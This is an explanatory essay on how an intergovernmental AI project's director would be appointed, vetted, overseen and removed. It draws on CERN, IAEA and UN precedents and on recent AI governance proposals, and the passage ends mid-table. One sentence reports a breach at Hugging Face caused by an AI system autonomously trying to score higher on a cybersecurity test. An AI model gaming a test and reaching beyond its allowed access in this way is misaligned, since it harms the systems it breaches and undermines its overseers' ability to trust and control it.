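# Appointing, overseeing and removing the director of an intergovernmental AI project

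## What the director would do and who would supervise the office

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, to carry out a shared task. Examples include CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva; the World Health Organization (WHO); and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In each, the member states choose a chief executive, must supervise that person, and sometimes want to remove them. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that governments develop advanced AI in such an organisation. Its chief executive might hold more practical power than any international official has had, so the rules for choosing, supervising and dismissing that person matter more than usual.

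### The parts of an intergovernmental organisation

The rules for the director start with the charter, the treaty or founding agreement that creates the organisation and sets its powers. CERN's is a convention of 1953, and WHO's is a constitution of 1946. A charter is hard to change once signed, because an amendment usually needs the support of a large majority of members and often national ratification as well. Anything the founders leave out about the director therefore tends to stay out until somebody has to fill the gap during a dispute.

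Representatives of the member states meet in a council, which appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and decides policy. At the IAEA this body is the Board of Governors; WHO splits the work between an Executive Board and a yearly World Health Assembly. The representatives are mostly diplomats and officials acting on instructions from their governments, and they meet a few times a year.

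The chief executive, called the director here, runs the organisation between council meetings. The official title is Director-General at CERN, WHO and the IAEA, Secretary-General at the United Nations and Interpol, and Prosecutor for the official who leads investigations at the International Criminal Court. The director hires the staff, spends the money the council has approved, signs contracts and speaks for the organisation. Charters normally forbid the director and the staff to take instructions from any single government, including their own. The director answers to the council as a whole, not to any one member.

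Under treaties on privileges and immunities, national courts may not try international officials for acts done in the course of duty unless the organisation waives their immunity. This stops a host state from arresting an official whose findings it dislikes. The organisation itself is also immune, so an employee with a grievance cannot sue it in an ordinary court. To make up for this, organisations accept the jurisdiction of an administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva serves several dozen organisations. A dismissed director can also go to such a tribunal, and the council may then have to defend its reasons before judges.

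### Joint AI projects so far

As of December 2026, no intergovernmental organisation develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Bostrom (2025) noted the same in mid-2025 in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*.

The nearest thing to an intergovernmental AI project is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a venture between governments and companies that has not begun work. The French presidency announced it a few days ago, on 2 December 2026, in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries are behind it. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the non-profit project combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start in the second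 quarter of 2027.

Governments have also discussed inspection. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. An inspectorate would also need a director, but that director would examine other organizations' models, whereas the head of a joint development project would hold the project's own models.

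### What the proposals say about a chief executive

Only one of the main proposals describes the office in any detail. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory headed by an Executive Director, with a council of member-state representatives above the director. The council would appoint the director and find a replacement if necessary. It would receive quarterly reports and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but stay out of daily operations.

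Under one proposal, the council would be made up of political delegates, not scientists or industry leaders. The reasoning is that AI is already a political matter, and a council with only the appearance of neutrality would invite covert influence. An equal concern is that governments with a say over programme funding might favour their own industries. The proposed model is the European Space Agency, where the council oversees strategy and the director has authority over operations.

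The Executive Director would have almost complete power inside the laboratory. Four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations, would share in internal decisions, but the Executive Director could overrule, appoint and dismiss all four. Petropoulos and colleagues defend this as efficient, because a chief executive has to be able to assemble a team. But the Director of Security, who shares responsibility for making sure that staff follow the laboratory's safety framework, would keep the job only as long as the Executive Director wished, and so would find it hard to refuse if the Executive Director wanted an exception to the framework. Independent expert boards would partly compensate for this. The only express limit on how the Executive Director organises the laboratory is that adding layers of management needs the council's permission.

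The blueprint's governance chapter sets no term of office for the director and gives no grounds for replacing them. Major decisions would need a supermajority of votes, weighted by each country's investment, but the blueprint does not specify whether replacing the director counts as major. It also leaves the founders to negotiate the thresholds for strategic decisions.

The text is inconsistent about who approves the "Responsible Governance Plan", which would fix in advance the events that trigger tighter checks on the laboratory as its models grow more capable. One passage requires approval from both the council and the Executive Director, while another gives final approval to the council. The difference matters because under the first version a director could veto the plan for supervising the director more closely. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves trace administrative troubles at EuroHPC,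 the EU's joint supercomputing body, to ambiguities in its governance, and ask that the laboratory's founding rules state clearly who hires whom.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an earlier and more drastic plan, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, heavily guarded laboratory under an international treaty. It would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and the signatories would ban its development everywhere else. They considered how to select the researchers, weighing expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation, but did not provide for a director or a council.

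Hausenloy and colleagues assign several important decisions to the institution without naming a person in it to make them. The institution must abort a training run at signs of dangerous capabilities. It must also judge whether a model has been proven safe and, if not, halt further building until there is new evidence. Finally, it must vet research before sharing it with other scientists, including those from the signatory countries. This would let it withhold results from the governments that pay for them.

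The philosopher William MacAskill is far more specific about states and votes, but nearly as brief about management. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the body, and every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on its board of governors, which is equivalent to a council. MacAskill appends a draft treaty in plain English. Under its one-sentence section on management, the organisation contracts one or more companies to develop AGI. He gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The draft does not include a director. MacAskill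 calls the note work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, so he may not have left the director out deliberately.

If governments adopted this version, the person they most needed to supervise might be a contractor's chief executive. That person would owe the job to the company's board and ultimately to its shareholders. The council would be a customer of the company.

The organisation would be the company's customer. Under the draft treaty it owns the resulting models, and its council decides, by two thirds of the weighted votes, which company gets the contract and when to deploy or release a model. But none of these rights lets the council choose or remove the company's chief executive. If the council lost confidence in the chief executive, it could refuse to deploy the company's models, or it could hire another company, which would mean moving the largest training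 effort in the world to one of a few rivals because of one person. To act against the chief executive alone, the council would need a clause in the contract that let it approve the appointment and demand a replacement, and the draft has no such clause.

The organisation would presumably still want its own director, at least to manage the contract and the data centres. The founders would then have to settle whether the director or the contractor's head could order a training run to stop. Intelsat began with a contractor, the American company Comsat, managing its satellite system under the interim agreements of 1964. A director took over only in the 1970s.

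In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more corporations, rather than an intergovernmental organisation, would develop AGI. People and governments all over the world would buy shares, and the host country, probably the United States, would regulate the corporations. A corporation's board might meet more often than usual and have its own resources for internal oversight. The main text sets out no special procedure for choosing a chief executive, which leaves the ordinary corporate one, in which the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A foreign government would influence the choice through the votes attached to its shares, and Bostrom suggests capping any one country's holding, perhaps at 20%.

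Part of his case is that international organisations are often slow and may be unable to run a competitive AI project. He argues that they would also struggle with secrecy if they drew their staff from nearly 200 countries. The secrecy concern applies much more to a United Nations body than to a group of nine. The concern about slowness is harder to dismiss, and the obvious remedy is a director with wide powers to act alone.

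### How the office differs from running a physics laboratory

CERN is the most common comparison, and in some ways it fits. Its director manages a large budget, a staff from many countries and a unique machine. But CERN produces knowledge about particles, and its convention requires it to make its results public and to do no work for military purposes. A bad director could waste money and delay research by years, but a director or a thief could use little there to coerce people.

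An AI project's most valuable product would be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and a release cannot be undone. Whoever decides who may open the files, and under what security, controls what the member states joined to get. This is why MacAskill would split the weights among the founding members.

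The director would also control the computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. A data centre has more varied uses than a particle accelerator. It can train the next model, run many copies of the current one, or earn money from outside customers. In the blueprint, the laboratory's leadership would rent out the spare capacity. A council that approves the yearly budget would know how much the machines had cost, but it would have to be told what they were being used for at any given time.

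AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. The company says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. The company also says no AI system yet designs and builds its own successor without people.

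AI agents may matter to supervision mainly because they reduce the number of willing staff a director needs. A director of CERN who wanted something improper done would need help from many physicists and engineers, any of whom could refuse or talk to a member state. That informal check gets weaker as agents take over more of the work, though how much weaker is currently a guess. Agents also leave logs, and an auditor with full access to them might see more than a worried engineer would.

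The director's work is harder to supervise when AI development moves fast. Bostrom compares fast development to a military campaign, which no one can run by issuing regulations and which depends on commanders in the field using their judgement. He argues that the faster things move, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. That is a reason to give the director discretion, and equally a reason to choose the director with great care and to be able to remove a bad one quickly.

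A recent decision at Anthropic gives an idea of the timescale. In November 2026 its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security around the weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

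If the director of an intergovernmental project did the same and the council relied on quarterly reports, a six-week delay could begin and end between two of them. Governments that had paid billions to be among the leaders in AI would learn only afterwards that they had lost part of their lead. A director who decided against a delay that the council would have wanted could also keep that decision from the council until the next report.

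The council would also have trouble checking what the director told it. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an insider would surely expose a fake one. A council with no information except the director's would be in the same position as those readers.

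Amodei's delay was planned, so a council could have debated it, but other decisions must be made too quickly for debate. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, caused by an AI system's autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

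An AI project's council could meet at short notice if its members kept representatives permanently at headquarters, as members of the UN Security Council do. But the delegates would still have to understand the technical problem and get instructions from their capitals, and meanwhile a training run would continue or an intruder would stay in the network. A charter can reasonably let the director stop work without waiting for the council, since a halted run can usually resume. The case for letting the director release a model alone is much weaker. MacAskill's draft treaty reserves deployment and the release of weights for the council, but its list of major decisions does not include pausing a training run.

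### A council of nine

Much of what follows depends on how many governments it takes to do something, so the example here is a council of nine states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These are the founding members in MacAskill's note for Forethought. He would weight their votes by investment, with a majority for the United States, but in this example each state has one vote, as at CERN.

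A simple majority of all nine members is five votes, and a two-thirds majority is six. Four states are therefore enough to form a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision under the two-thirds rule. If the charter required a two-thirds majority to dismiss the director, a director who kept the support of four governments could stay in office even if the other five voted for dismissal.

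## Finding and vetting candidates

Nine governments need a list of candidates before they can vote on a director. At CERN, people apply for the job and a search committee picks a shortlist for the council. At the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO), only governments can nominate candidates. Both methods limit the vote to far fewer people than could do the job.

### Search committees and government nominations

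A search committee mostly finds people with high standing in their profession. Its members can judge technical work that a diplomat could not, and they can approach good candidates who would never campaign for public office. But they tend to favour people they already know. They may also be poor judges of whether a candidate can keep the support of a group of governments, which is a large part of the job.

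This method suits physics better than AI. Particle physicists publish nearly everything and work in large collaborations, so a committee can find out fairly easily who is good. Much of the best work in frontier AI stays inside companies. A committee assessing someone from one of these companies would depend on colleagues' opinions, and many of those colleagues own shares in the company or a competitor.

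Governments tend to nominate people with political experience. In April 2026, the candidates for UN Secretary-General were two former presidents and the heads of two international agencies, according to the UN news site PassBlue (*Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race*, 2026). Such candidates know how to deal with governments, and each has the backing of at least one. But relying on governments for nominations misses anyone whose government is hostile to them or prefers someone else.

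How many good candidates a nomination process misses depends partly on who may nominate whom. Under the procedure in WTO (2020), members may nominate only their own nationals. The UN's rule is looser, as the list of nominees in United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* shows. Chile, Brazil and Mexico jointly nominated Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, in February 2026. Chile withdrew its nomination in March, but Bachelet could stay in the race because Brazil and Mexico still backed her. Under the WTO's rule, her own government could presumably have ended her candidacy. A weakness of the looser rule is that a sponsor with little at stake can easily drop a candidate. The Maldives nominated Virginia Gamba, an Argentine, on 11 March and withdrew the nomination two weeks later.

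For a nine-member AI project, the WTO's rule would probably do the most harm. Many of the people qualified to run the project are American, and the rule would let the United States government decide which one of them the other eight members could consider. A researcher who had criticised that government's AI policy would have little chance. It would be better to let people apply directly, let any member send names to the same search committee, and hold everyone to the same criteria. The council should also see the full list of applicants so it can ask why the committee left somebody out.

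### CERN's procedure, step by step

CERN starts with an open call. In 2024, applicants had to send a letter of interest and a CV to the council's secretariat before 31 May, and did not need a government's nomination. They needed outstanding expertise in particle physics or a closely related field, and experience of successfully managing a large project or organisation. They also needed the capacity to lead the laboratory and build consensus among its members, which is harder to judge from a CV than the other two requirements.

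A search committee then cuts the field to a shortlist. In 2014 CERN's committee put three candidates before the council, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council selects next director-general* (2014). The council "rapidly converged" on Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian physicist who had worked at CERN since 1994 and had led ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson. The council's president said that all three candidates had impressed its members, and that they chose Gianotti for her vision for CERN and her knowledge of the laboratory.

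CERN calls the stage at which the members settle on one name "convergence". This stage has no legal force, and the council's rules of procedure, CERN (2023), do not define it, although they do define consensus (general support, with no vote and no objection from any member). The members make the binding decision at a later session. Article VI of the CERN convention requires the votes of two thirds of all member states to appoint or dismiss a director. The members vote by secret ballot, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against because the two thirds is calculated from all members. In the nine-member example, a candidate would need six votes even if two governments stayed away.

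The choice of Mark Thomson, a British physicist, followed the same course ten years later. The council selected him on 6 November 2024, as Nikhef's *CERN Council selects Mark Thomson as next Director-General* (2024) reported that day. It formally appointed him at its session of 12–13 December. According to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twentieth Session of the Council* (2024), the president reported that the members had converged on Thomson, and the council later made the appointment in closed session. His five-year term began on 1 January 2026.

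CERN announced its next director five weeks before the vote that made the appointment official. The interval gives governments time to confirm their position, but a council that found something damaging about the candidate in those weeks would have to reverse itself in public. Any vetting therefore has to be complete before the announcement.

CERN keeps the rest of the process private. It treats documents about appointments as confidential, and the minutes of closed sessions normally record only the conclusions. The published account of Thomson's appointment is one sentence long. Confidentiality helps with recruitment because people can apply without their employers finding out, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee passed over a stronger candidate, or why. By contrast, the UN publishes its nominees' names and papers and webcasts dialogues with them, and WHO holds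 forums for its candidates.

CERN's timetable would be too slow for an AI project. Nineteen months passed between the deadline for applications and Thomson's first day. The call offered the new director a position at CERN for the whole of 2025, to consult people and get to know the laboratory. That suits an organisation that plans its machines decades ahead, but the field of AI would have changed a great deal by the time a new director arrived. The WTO's timetable is much shorter, with one month for nominations, three for candidates to make themselves known, and two for the members to decide.

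The convention sets the majority but leaves the detailed steps to a separate document, CERN/2329, which the council can change without amending the treaty. CERN (2011) is one revision, and others followed in 2012 and 2014. According to the agenda in CERN's *Council* (2015), a closed session in December 2015 considered a summary of the 2014 search committee's work and a further revision. An AI project could easily copy this approach by fixing the majority in its charter and reviewing the search procedure after each use.

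### Reappointing a director

In November 2019 CERN's council chose Gianotti again, for a term starting in January 2021. She was the first CERN director to receive a full second term, according to the European Physical Society's notice *CERN Council appoints Fabiola Gianotti for second term of office* (2019). As with a new director, the council made its selection in November and the formal appointment in December. The current rules also require a secret ballot for reappointments, and they don't list a lower majority for reappointing a director than for appointing a new one.

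In 2014 the council had to predict how Gianotti would run the laboratory. By 2019 it had watched her do it for almost four years, which is much better evidence than any interview, and its president justified reappointing her by her record in office. But the council learns less about the alternatives at reappointment, because strong outsiders may not bother to apply against a director who looks likely to win. If it votes first on whether to keep the director and opens a search only when the answer is no, it will keep a director without finding out who else was available. Opening a search every time may still draw a weak field, and may offend a director the council wants to keep.

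A sitting director also has advantages over other candidates. Under CERN's rules, the director is the council's secretary, helps the president prepare the agenda, and regularly attends closed sessions. The general rules make no exception for sessions about the director's own future, although the separate appointment procedure could. An AI project's charter should require the director to leave the room for such discussions and someone else to provide the council's staff for them. CERN avoided the problem in its 2024 call by offering "a single fixed period of five years", though banning second terms has its own disadvantages.

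### Checking a candidate's past

CERN asked candidates for a letter and a CV. The UN requires a vision statement, a CV and a disclosure of campaign financing. None of these documents is designed to reveal misconduct. Candidates choose what to put in their CVs, and the governments that nominate them have little reason to investigate them.

A recent case at the IAEA shows what such papers can miss. In September 2026 the agency suspended Mikhail Chudakov, a Russian who had headed its nuclear energy department since 2015. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) traces the suspension to an ethics investigation into a book he had published under a pseudonym, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities. References would probably not reveal a pseudonymous book. A signed declaration might not either, but if it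 proved false, the council would have a clear ground for dismissal.

The declaration should cover past complaints, investigations and legal settlements, including any that ended without a finding. The committee should then contact former employers and subordinates itself, not only the referees the candidate picked. UN organisations can also consult ClearCheck, a shared database of former staff with proven or unresolved allegations of sexual misconduct, but it would be of little use for a candidate who had spent their career in AI companies. Former colleagues there may have signed agreements not to criticise the company, so the committee would need to ask the company to release them.

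These checks can be unfair, because an unproven complaint can end a candidacy, and a rival or a hostile government might make one for that purpose. It is probably safest for a few investigators from outside the organisation to do the checks, show the candidate anything adverse, and report to the council only after hearing the candidate's reply.

### Who pays for the campaign

Candidates for UN Secretary-General travel for months to meet governments, and the UN's disclosure rule is meant to reveal who pays for this. The statements so far contain very little information. Rafael Grossi, the director of the IAEA and Argentina's nominee, filed one sentence saying that he would use his own money, as PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* reported. Costa Rica's statement on Rebeca Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), said only that the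 money would come from "public and private sources", without naming them.

Another weakness is that candidates disclose their funding when a government nominates them and need not update it. A former senior UN official told PassBlue that a candidate could list respectable donors when nominated and take money from anyone the day after. An AI project could close both gaps by requiring candidates to name every donor, state the amount each gave, and update this information until the appointment. It would need such a rule even if it used a search committee, because AI companies would have strong reasons to help a friendly candidate and could do so by lending staff or paying for travel.

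### Candidates who keep another international post

The General Assembly said in a September 2025 resolution that candidates with posts in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. The presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council repeated the request in a joint letter in November. Grossi and Grynspan both held international posts when they entered the race, and they made opposite choices about whether to suspend their work.

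Grynspan went on leave, and her deputy became acting head from 1 April to 30 September 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Mr. Pedro Manuel Moreno*. The race lasted longer, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026) still listed her as on leave on 28 October.

Grossi stayed in his post, telling PassBlue that the resolution only obliged him to consider the matter, that he had done so, and that the nature of his job required him to continue. The IAEA was then trying to prevent an accident at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and to find out what was happening at Iran's nuclear sites. A director who has personal relationships with all sides in such a crisis is hard to replace for most of a year. Sam Daws, a former UN official, added that the IAEA is outside the core UN system, but later wrote that the guidance probably did apply to Grossi.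 A strict rule might also discourage good officials from running.

The first argument against staying is that it is unfair to outsiders, who have to pay for their own access to ministers, while the head of an agency meets them routinely and travels at the agency's expense. Grossi also may not have been indispensable, since an agency head should have deputies who can take over. Grynspan made this argument about her own agency, though a deputy would find it harder to run an inspectorate in wartime.

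The more serious objection is that the candidate needs votes from governments that the agency supervises. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. The former UN official imagined a new incident at Zaporizhzhia in which Russia told Grossi to back off. Grossi would know that Russia could end his candidacy, a pressure that an acting director would not face.

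A similar case arose in November 2026, over an appointment rather than an inspection. On 16 November Grossi sent the IAEA's board a note about senior posts. It proposed replacing Chudakov with Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, according to the Associated Press report *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (ABC News, 2026). Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of Zaporizhzhia. The note also proposed an American for another deputy post. Four days later the Security Council held its ninth informal ballot on candidates for UN secretary-general, and leaked results put Grossi second, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026). Russia and the United States both have vetoes. Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for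 UN chief* (2026) covers a tenth ballot on 30 November, after which the contest was still open.

Ukraine's foreign minister referred to the campaign in objecting to the appointment. Grossi replied that he appoints individuals, not countries, and chooses them for their technical ability. There is no evidence that he traded the post for support, and the choice has ordinary explanations. A Russian had held the post before, and the IAEA's statute leaves staff appointments to the director. Even Alexander Nikitin of the environmental organisation Bellona, who criticised the appointment, told Digges that it fitted the agency's approach to Russia since the full-scale invasion. But outsiders cannot tell whether Grossi would have made the same choice without a campaign. If a deputy had been in charge, Ukraine could still have objected to Ferapontov, but it could not have cited Grossi's candidacy.

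An AI project should therefore require any candidate who heads another public body or an AI company to take leave, and should write the same rule into its own director's contract. The leave should run from when the candidate enters the race until it ends, since a fixed end date can come too early, as Grynspan's did. This is another reason to keep the selection short, since many organisations that would accept their head's absence for two months would object to ten.

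### What an AI project would have to add

The director would have access to model weights and details of how the project protects them, and would therefore need a security clearance, a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets. Governments normally issue clearances to their own nationals. In NATO, each member vets its own citizens and the other members accept the result. The nine governments could do the same, but some of them might not want to rely on a single foreign agency's judgement about the person with the most access.

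If each government ran its own check instead, any one of them could block an appointment by refusing clearance, and could keep its reasons secret. The other eight could not tell whether the refusal rested on real intelligence or on a preference for another candidate. One remedy is to make the objecting government show its evidence to a small panel of cleared officials from several members, and to let the council overrule the objection by a two-thirds majority of all members. Intelligence agencies would dislike this, because evidence about a person can expose its source. They might accept it more easily if the panel looked only at the three or so people on the shortlist.

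Rules on financial conflicts of interest would need to be stricter than at CERN, because the director's decisions about pausing, releasing or licensing a model could move the share price of every large AI company. Disclosing holdings would not be enough, since the director would still gain or lose by each decision. Candidates should agree to sell shares and options in AI companies, chip makers and data-centre firms before taking office, and the rule should cover their spouses too. A blind trust, where a trustee manages the shares without telling the owner, does not help much if the owner knows what went in and the trustee has not sold it. Shares that a former employer has promised but not yet handed over create a worse conflict, because the employer may be able to cancel them. Some good candidates would refuse to give up a fortune for a public salary, and the project would have to do without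 them or pay more.

Past employment is harder to deal with, because a candidate cannot sell it. If a private company builds the models under contract, the director might have to supervise a former employer. The IAEA had a similar problem with Chudakov, who had held senior positions at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, before taking over the agency's nuclear energy department. Critics objected to those ties for years, and Greenpeace called for his suspension in 2022, but the agency eventually suspended him because of the book. Members worried about a candidate's former employer have to set their conditions before the appointment.

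A ban on former employees of the contractor would be simple, but it could exclude many of the people who know how to run a frontier training effort. Requiring the director to stay out of all decisions about the contractor would be worse, because those decisions would be most of the job. The council could instead award and renew the contract itself, have someone other than the director report to it on the contractor's performance, and bar the director from returning to the company for several years after leaving the project. Members of the search committee should also disclose their ties to the companies, since an expert who understands the work well enough to judge the candidates may well have been paid by one of those companies.

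## Holding the vote and dealing with deadlock

After the vetting, the council has to agree on one person. How hard that is depends on how many votes a winner needs, how the council counts abstentions, whether weak candidates drop out between ballots, and whether any government has a veto. At the IAEA in 2009, one abstention settled the contest. At the United Nations, ten ballots had produced no winner by the end of November 2026.

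### Votes needed to win and to block

In the nine-member example, a candidate with five supporters wins under a simple majority but is one vote short of two thirds. The higher threshold gives a new director broader support, which matters because the director will need money and cooperation from all nine members. But it can cause deadlock even when most governments agree on one candidate.

CERN requires the votes of two thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the candidate. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two thirds of the members "present and voting" and count members who abstain as not voting, so abstentions can reduce the number of votes a candidate needs. If the nine states adopted the IAEA's rule, a candidate would still need six votes after one abstention, but only five after two and four after three. A director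 could therefore take office with the support of only four of the nine governments, even though four votes against would block the appointment if all nine voted.

One practical advantage of the IAEA's rule is that a government that dislikes a candidate can let the appointment through without endorsing it, whereas under CERN's rule it would have to vote yes. Counting all members still seems safer for appointing the head of an AI project, because a director with four supporters would start work with most member states opposed or uncommitted.

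Both organisations vote by secret ballot. This protects a small member that votes against a powerful one's candidate, and it makes votes harder to buy because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. But it also lets a government promise its vote to two candidates, and during a deadlock it means nobody can be sure which governments still need persuading. Secrecy is weaker in a council of nine than on a board of 35, because diplomats can often guess how eight colleagues voted.

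### The IAEA elections of 2009 and 2019

The IAEA's board has a detailed procedure for choosing a director, which the former agency official Tariq Rauf described in *The IAEA* (2019) while the board was looking for one. The board drops the candidate with the fewest votes after each ballot until two remain, then holds up to three more ballots between those two. If neither wins two thirds of the votes cast, another ballot establishes who is ahead, and the board votes yes or no on that person alone. If the leader fails, the board holds a yes-or-no vote on the runner-up. If both fail, the board discards the whole list and asks for new nominations, and governments may nominate the same people again.

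Two thirds of 35 is 23⅓, so a candidate needs 24 votes when every member votes, and 12 members can block the appointment. If one member abstains, two thirds of the remaining 34 votes is 22⅔, so 23 votes are enough.

In 2009 the main contenders were Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat with Western support, and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, whom many developing countries preferred. Amano led in three ballots on 26 March but fell short of 24 votes each time, as DW's *Failed Vote* (2009) reported. The next day he led 23 to 12, according to World Nuclear News' *Start again in Vienna* (2009), and the board moved to the yes-or-no votes. Amano received 22 votes in favour and 12 against, with one abstention. The abstention lowered the requirement from 24 to 23, but he had lost a supporter since the previous ballot and was again one vote short. Minty received 15 in favour and 19 against, also with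 one abstention.

The two candidates' yes votes add up to 37 on a board of 35, so at least two members were willing to accept either man. The earlier ballots could not have shown this, because each member could vote for only one candidate.

The board discarded the list, and its chair gave governments four weeks to submit names, as the IAEA (2009) announced. Both men ran again, along with three others. In a straw poll on 9 June, Amano received 20 votes, Minty 11 and Luis Echávarri of Spain four, while the candidates from Slovenia and Belgium received none, according to the IAEA's notice on resuming the process (2009).

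Only Amano, Minty and Echávarri remained on 2 July. World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009) gives the day's counts. Amano began with 20 votes, Minty with 10 and Echávarri with five. After Echávarri was eliminated, three ballots in a row gave Amano 23 votes and Minty 12, the same split as on 27 March. The board then held a yes-or-no vote on Amano, in which 23 members voted for him, 11 voted against and one abstained, according to The Himalayan Times' *IAEA picks Jap envoy as new head* (2009). Because the abstention left only 34 votes to count, 23 was enough.

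Reopening nominations had therefore added three months, and Amano received no more votes in July than in his best result in March. The agency had time for the delay because the outgoing director's term ran until 30 November. Under CERN's rule, Amano would have lost the July vote too, and the board would have had to start a third time.

A rule that lets one abstention decide the result also makes that abstention very valuable. Rauf objects to the yes-or-no vote on the leader because everyone knows who is ahead and roughly how many more votes they need, which invites private deals to get them. He does not accuse anyone of buying the abstention in 2009, but he cites a report from that year by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are run. Its inspectors had heard allegations that candidates for top UN posts, or their governments, had offered delegates gifts, jobs and donations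 for votes. Rauf would have the board hold the last ballots without a break and start afresh if nobody wins. That would leave less time for deals, but delegates would also have less chance to ask their governments whether they may compromise.

IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano died in office in July 2019. Three candidates remained by the first formal ballot that October, in which Rafael Grossi of Argentina won 15 votes, Cornel Feruta of Romania 14 and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso five, according to the IAEA (2019). Zerbo dropped out under the elimination rule, and Feruta led Grossi by 17 to 16 in the next ballot. Grossi then led by 20 to 14, according to the IAEA, which announced a further round. He won that round by 24 votes to 10 with one abstention, according to Eghtesad Online. He needed two thirds of the 34 votes cast, or 23, and his 24 would also have been enough if the rule had required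 two thirds of all 35 members.

Feruta was the agency's acting director at the time. He had 14 supporters, two more than a blocking minority required, so they could have kept him in charge for longer by refusing to change their votes. Some of them changed their votes anyway. Their reasons are not public, but the case is at least evidence that a group able to block will not always do so.

Elimination has a weakness that neither election clearly showed. Suppose four of the nine states prefer candidate A, three prefer B and two prefer C, but all nine would accept C. The council drops C after the first ballot. If C's two supporters then split, A has five votes and B has four, and neither has the six needed. If the council had first voted yes or no on each candidate, C could have won with nine votes.

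### The deadlock over the next UN Secretary-General

The UN Security Council polls its 15 members on each candidate for Secretary-General separately. In these straw polls, members mark "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion" for every name, and can encourage as many people as they like. Once a clear favourite emerges, the Security Council votes on a formal recommendation, which needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The recommendation then goes to the General Assembly, which has never rejected one, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). In 2016 the Security Council needed six rounds of straw polls to settle on António Guterres.

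In an ordinary secret ballot, nobody can tell whether a "discourage" vote comes from a government with a veto. The Security Council can deal with this by giving the permanent members red ballots, which show how many of them object but not which ones. In 2026 it did not do so until the sixth poll, on 16 October. Lederer (2026), in *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, reported that the three leading candidates each received two red "discourage" votes. The candidates were Grossi, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN. Grynspan had nine "encourage" votes, the minimum for a recommendation, but more support from the elected members could not have removed the permanent members' objections.

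Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, then withdrew, and Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, entered the race on 21 October. For the seventh poll, on 30 October, the members went back to ordinary ballots, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Leaked results gave Grynspan 11 "encourage" and four "discourage" votes, and Grossi nine and four. Using ordinary ballots was easier on the new candidate, but it also hid the number of likely vetoes.

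The Security Council used red ballots again for its tenth poll, on 30 November. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the counts for the four leading candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
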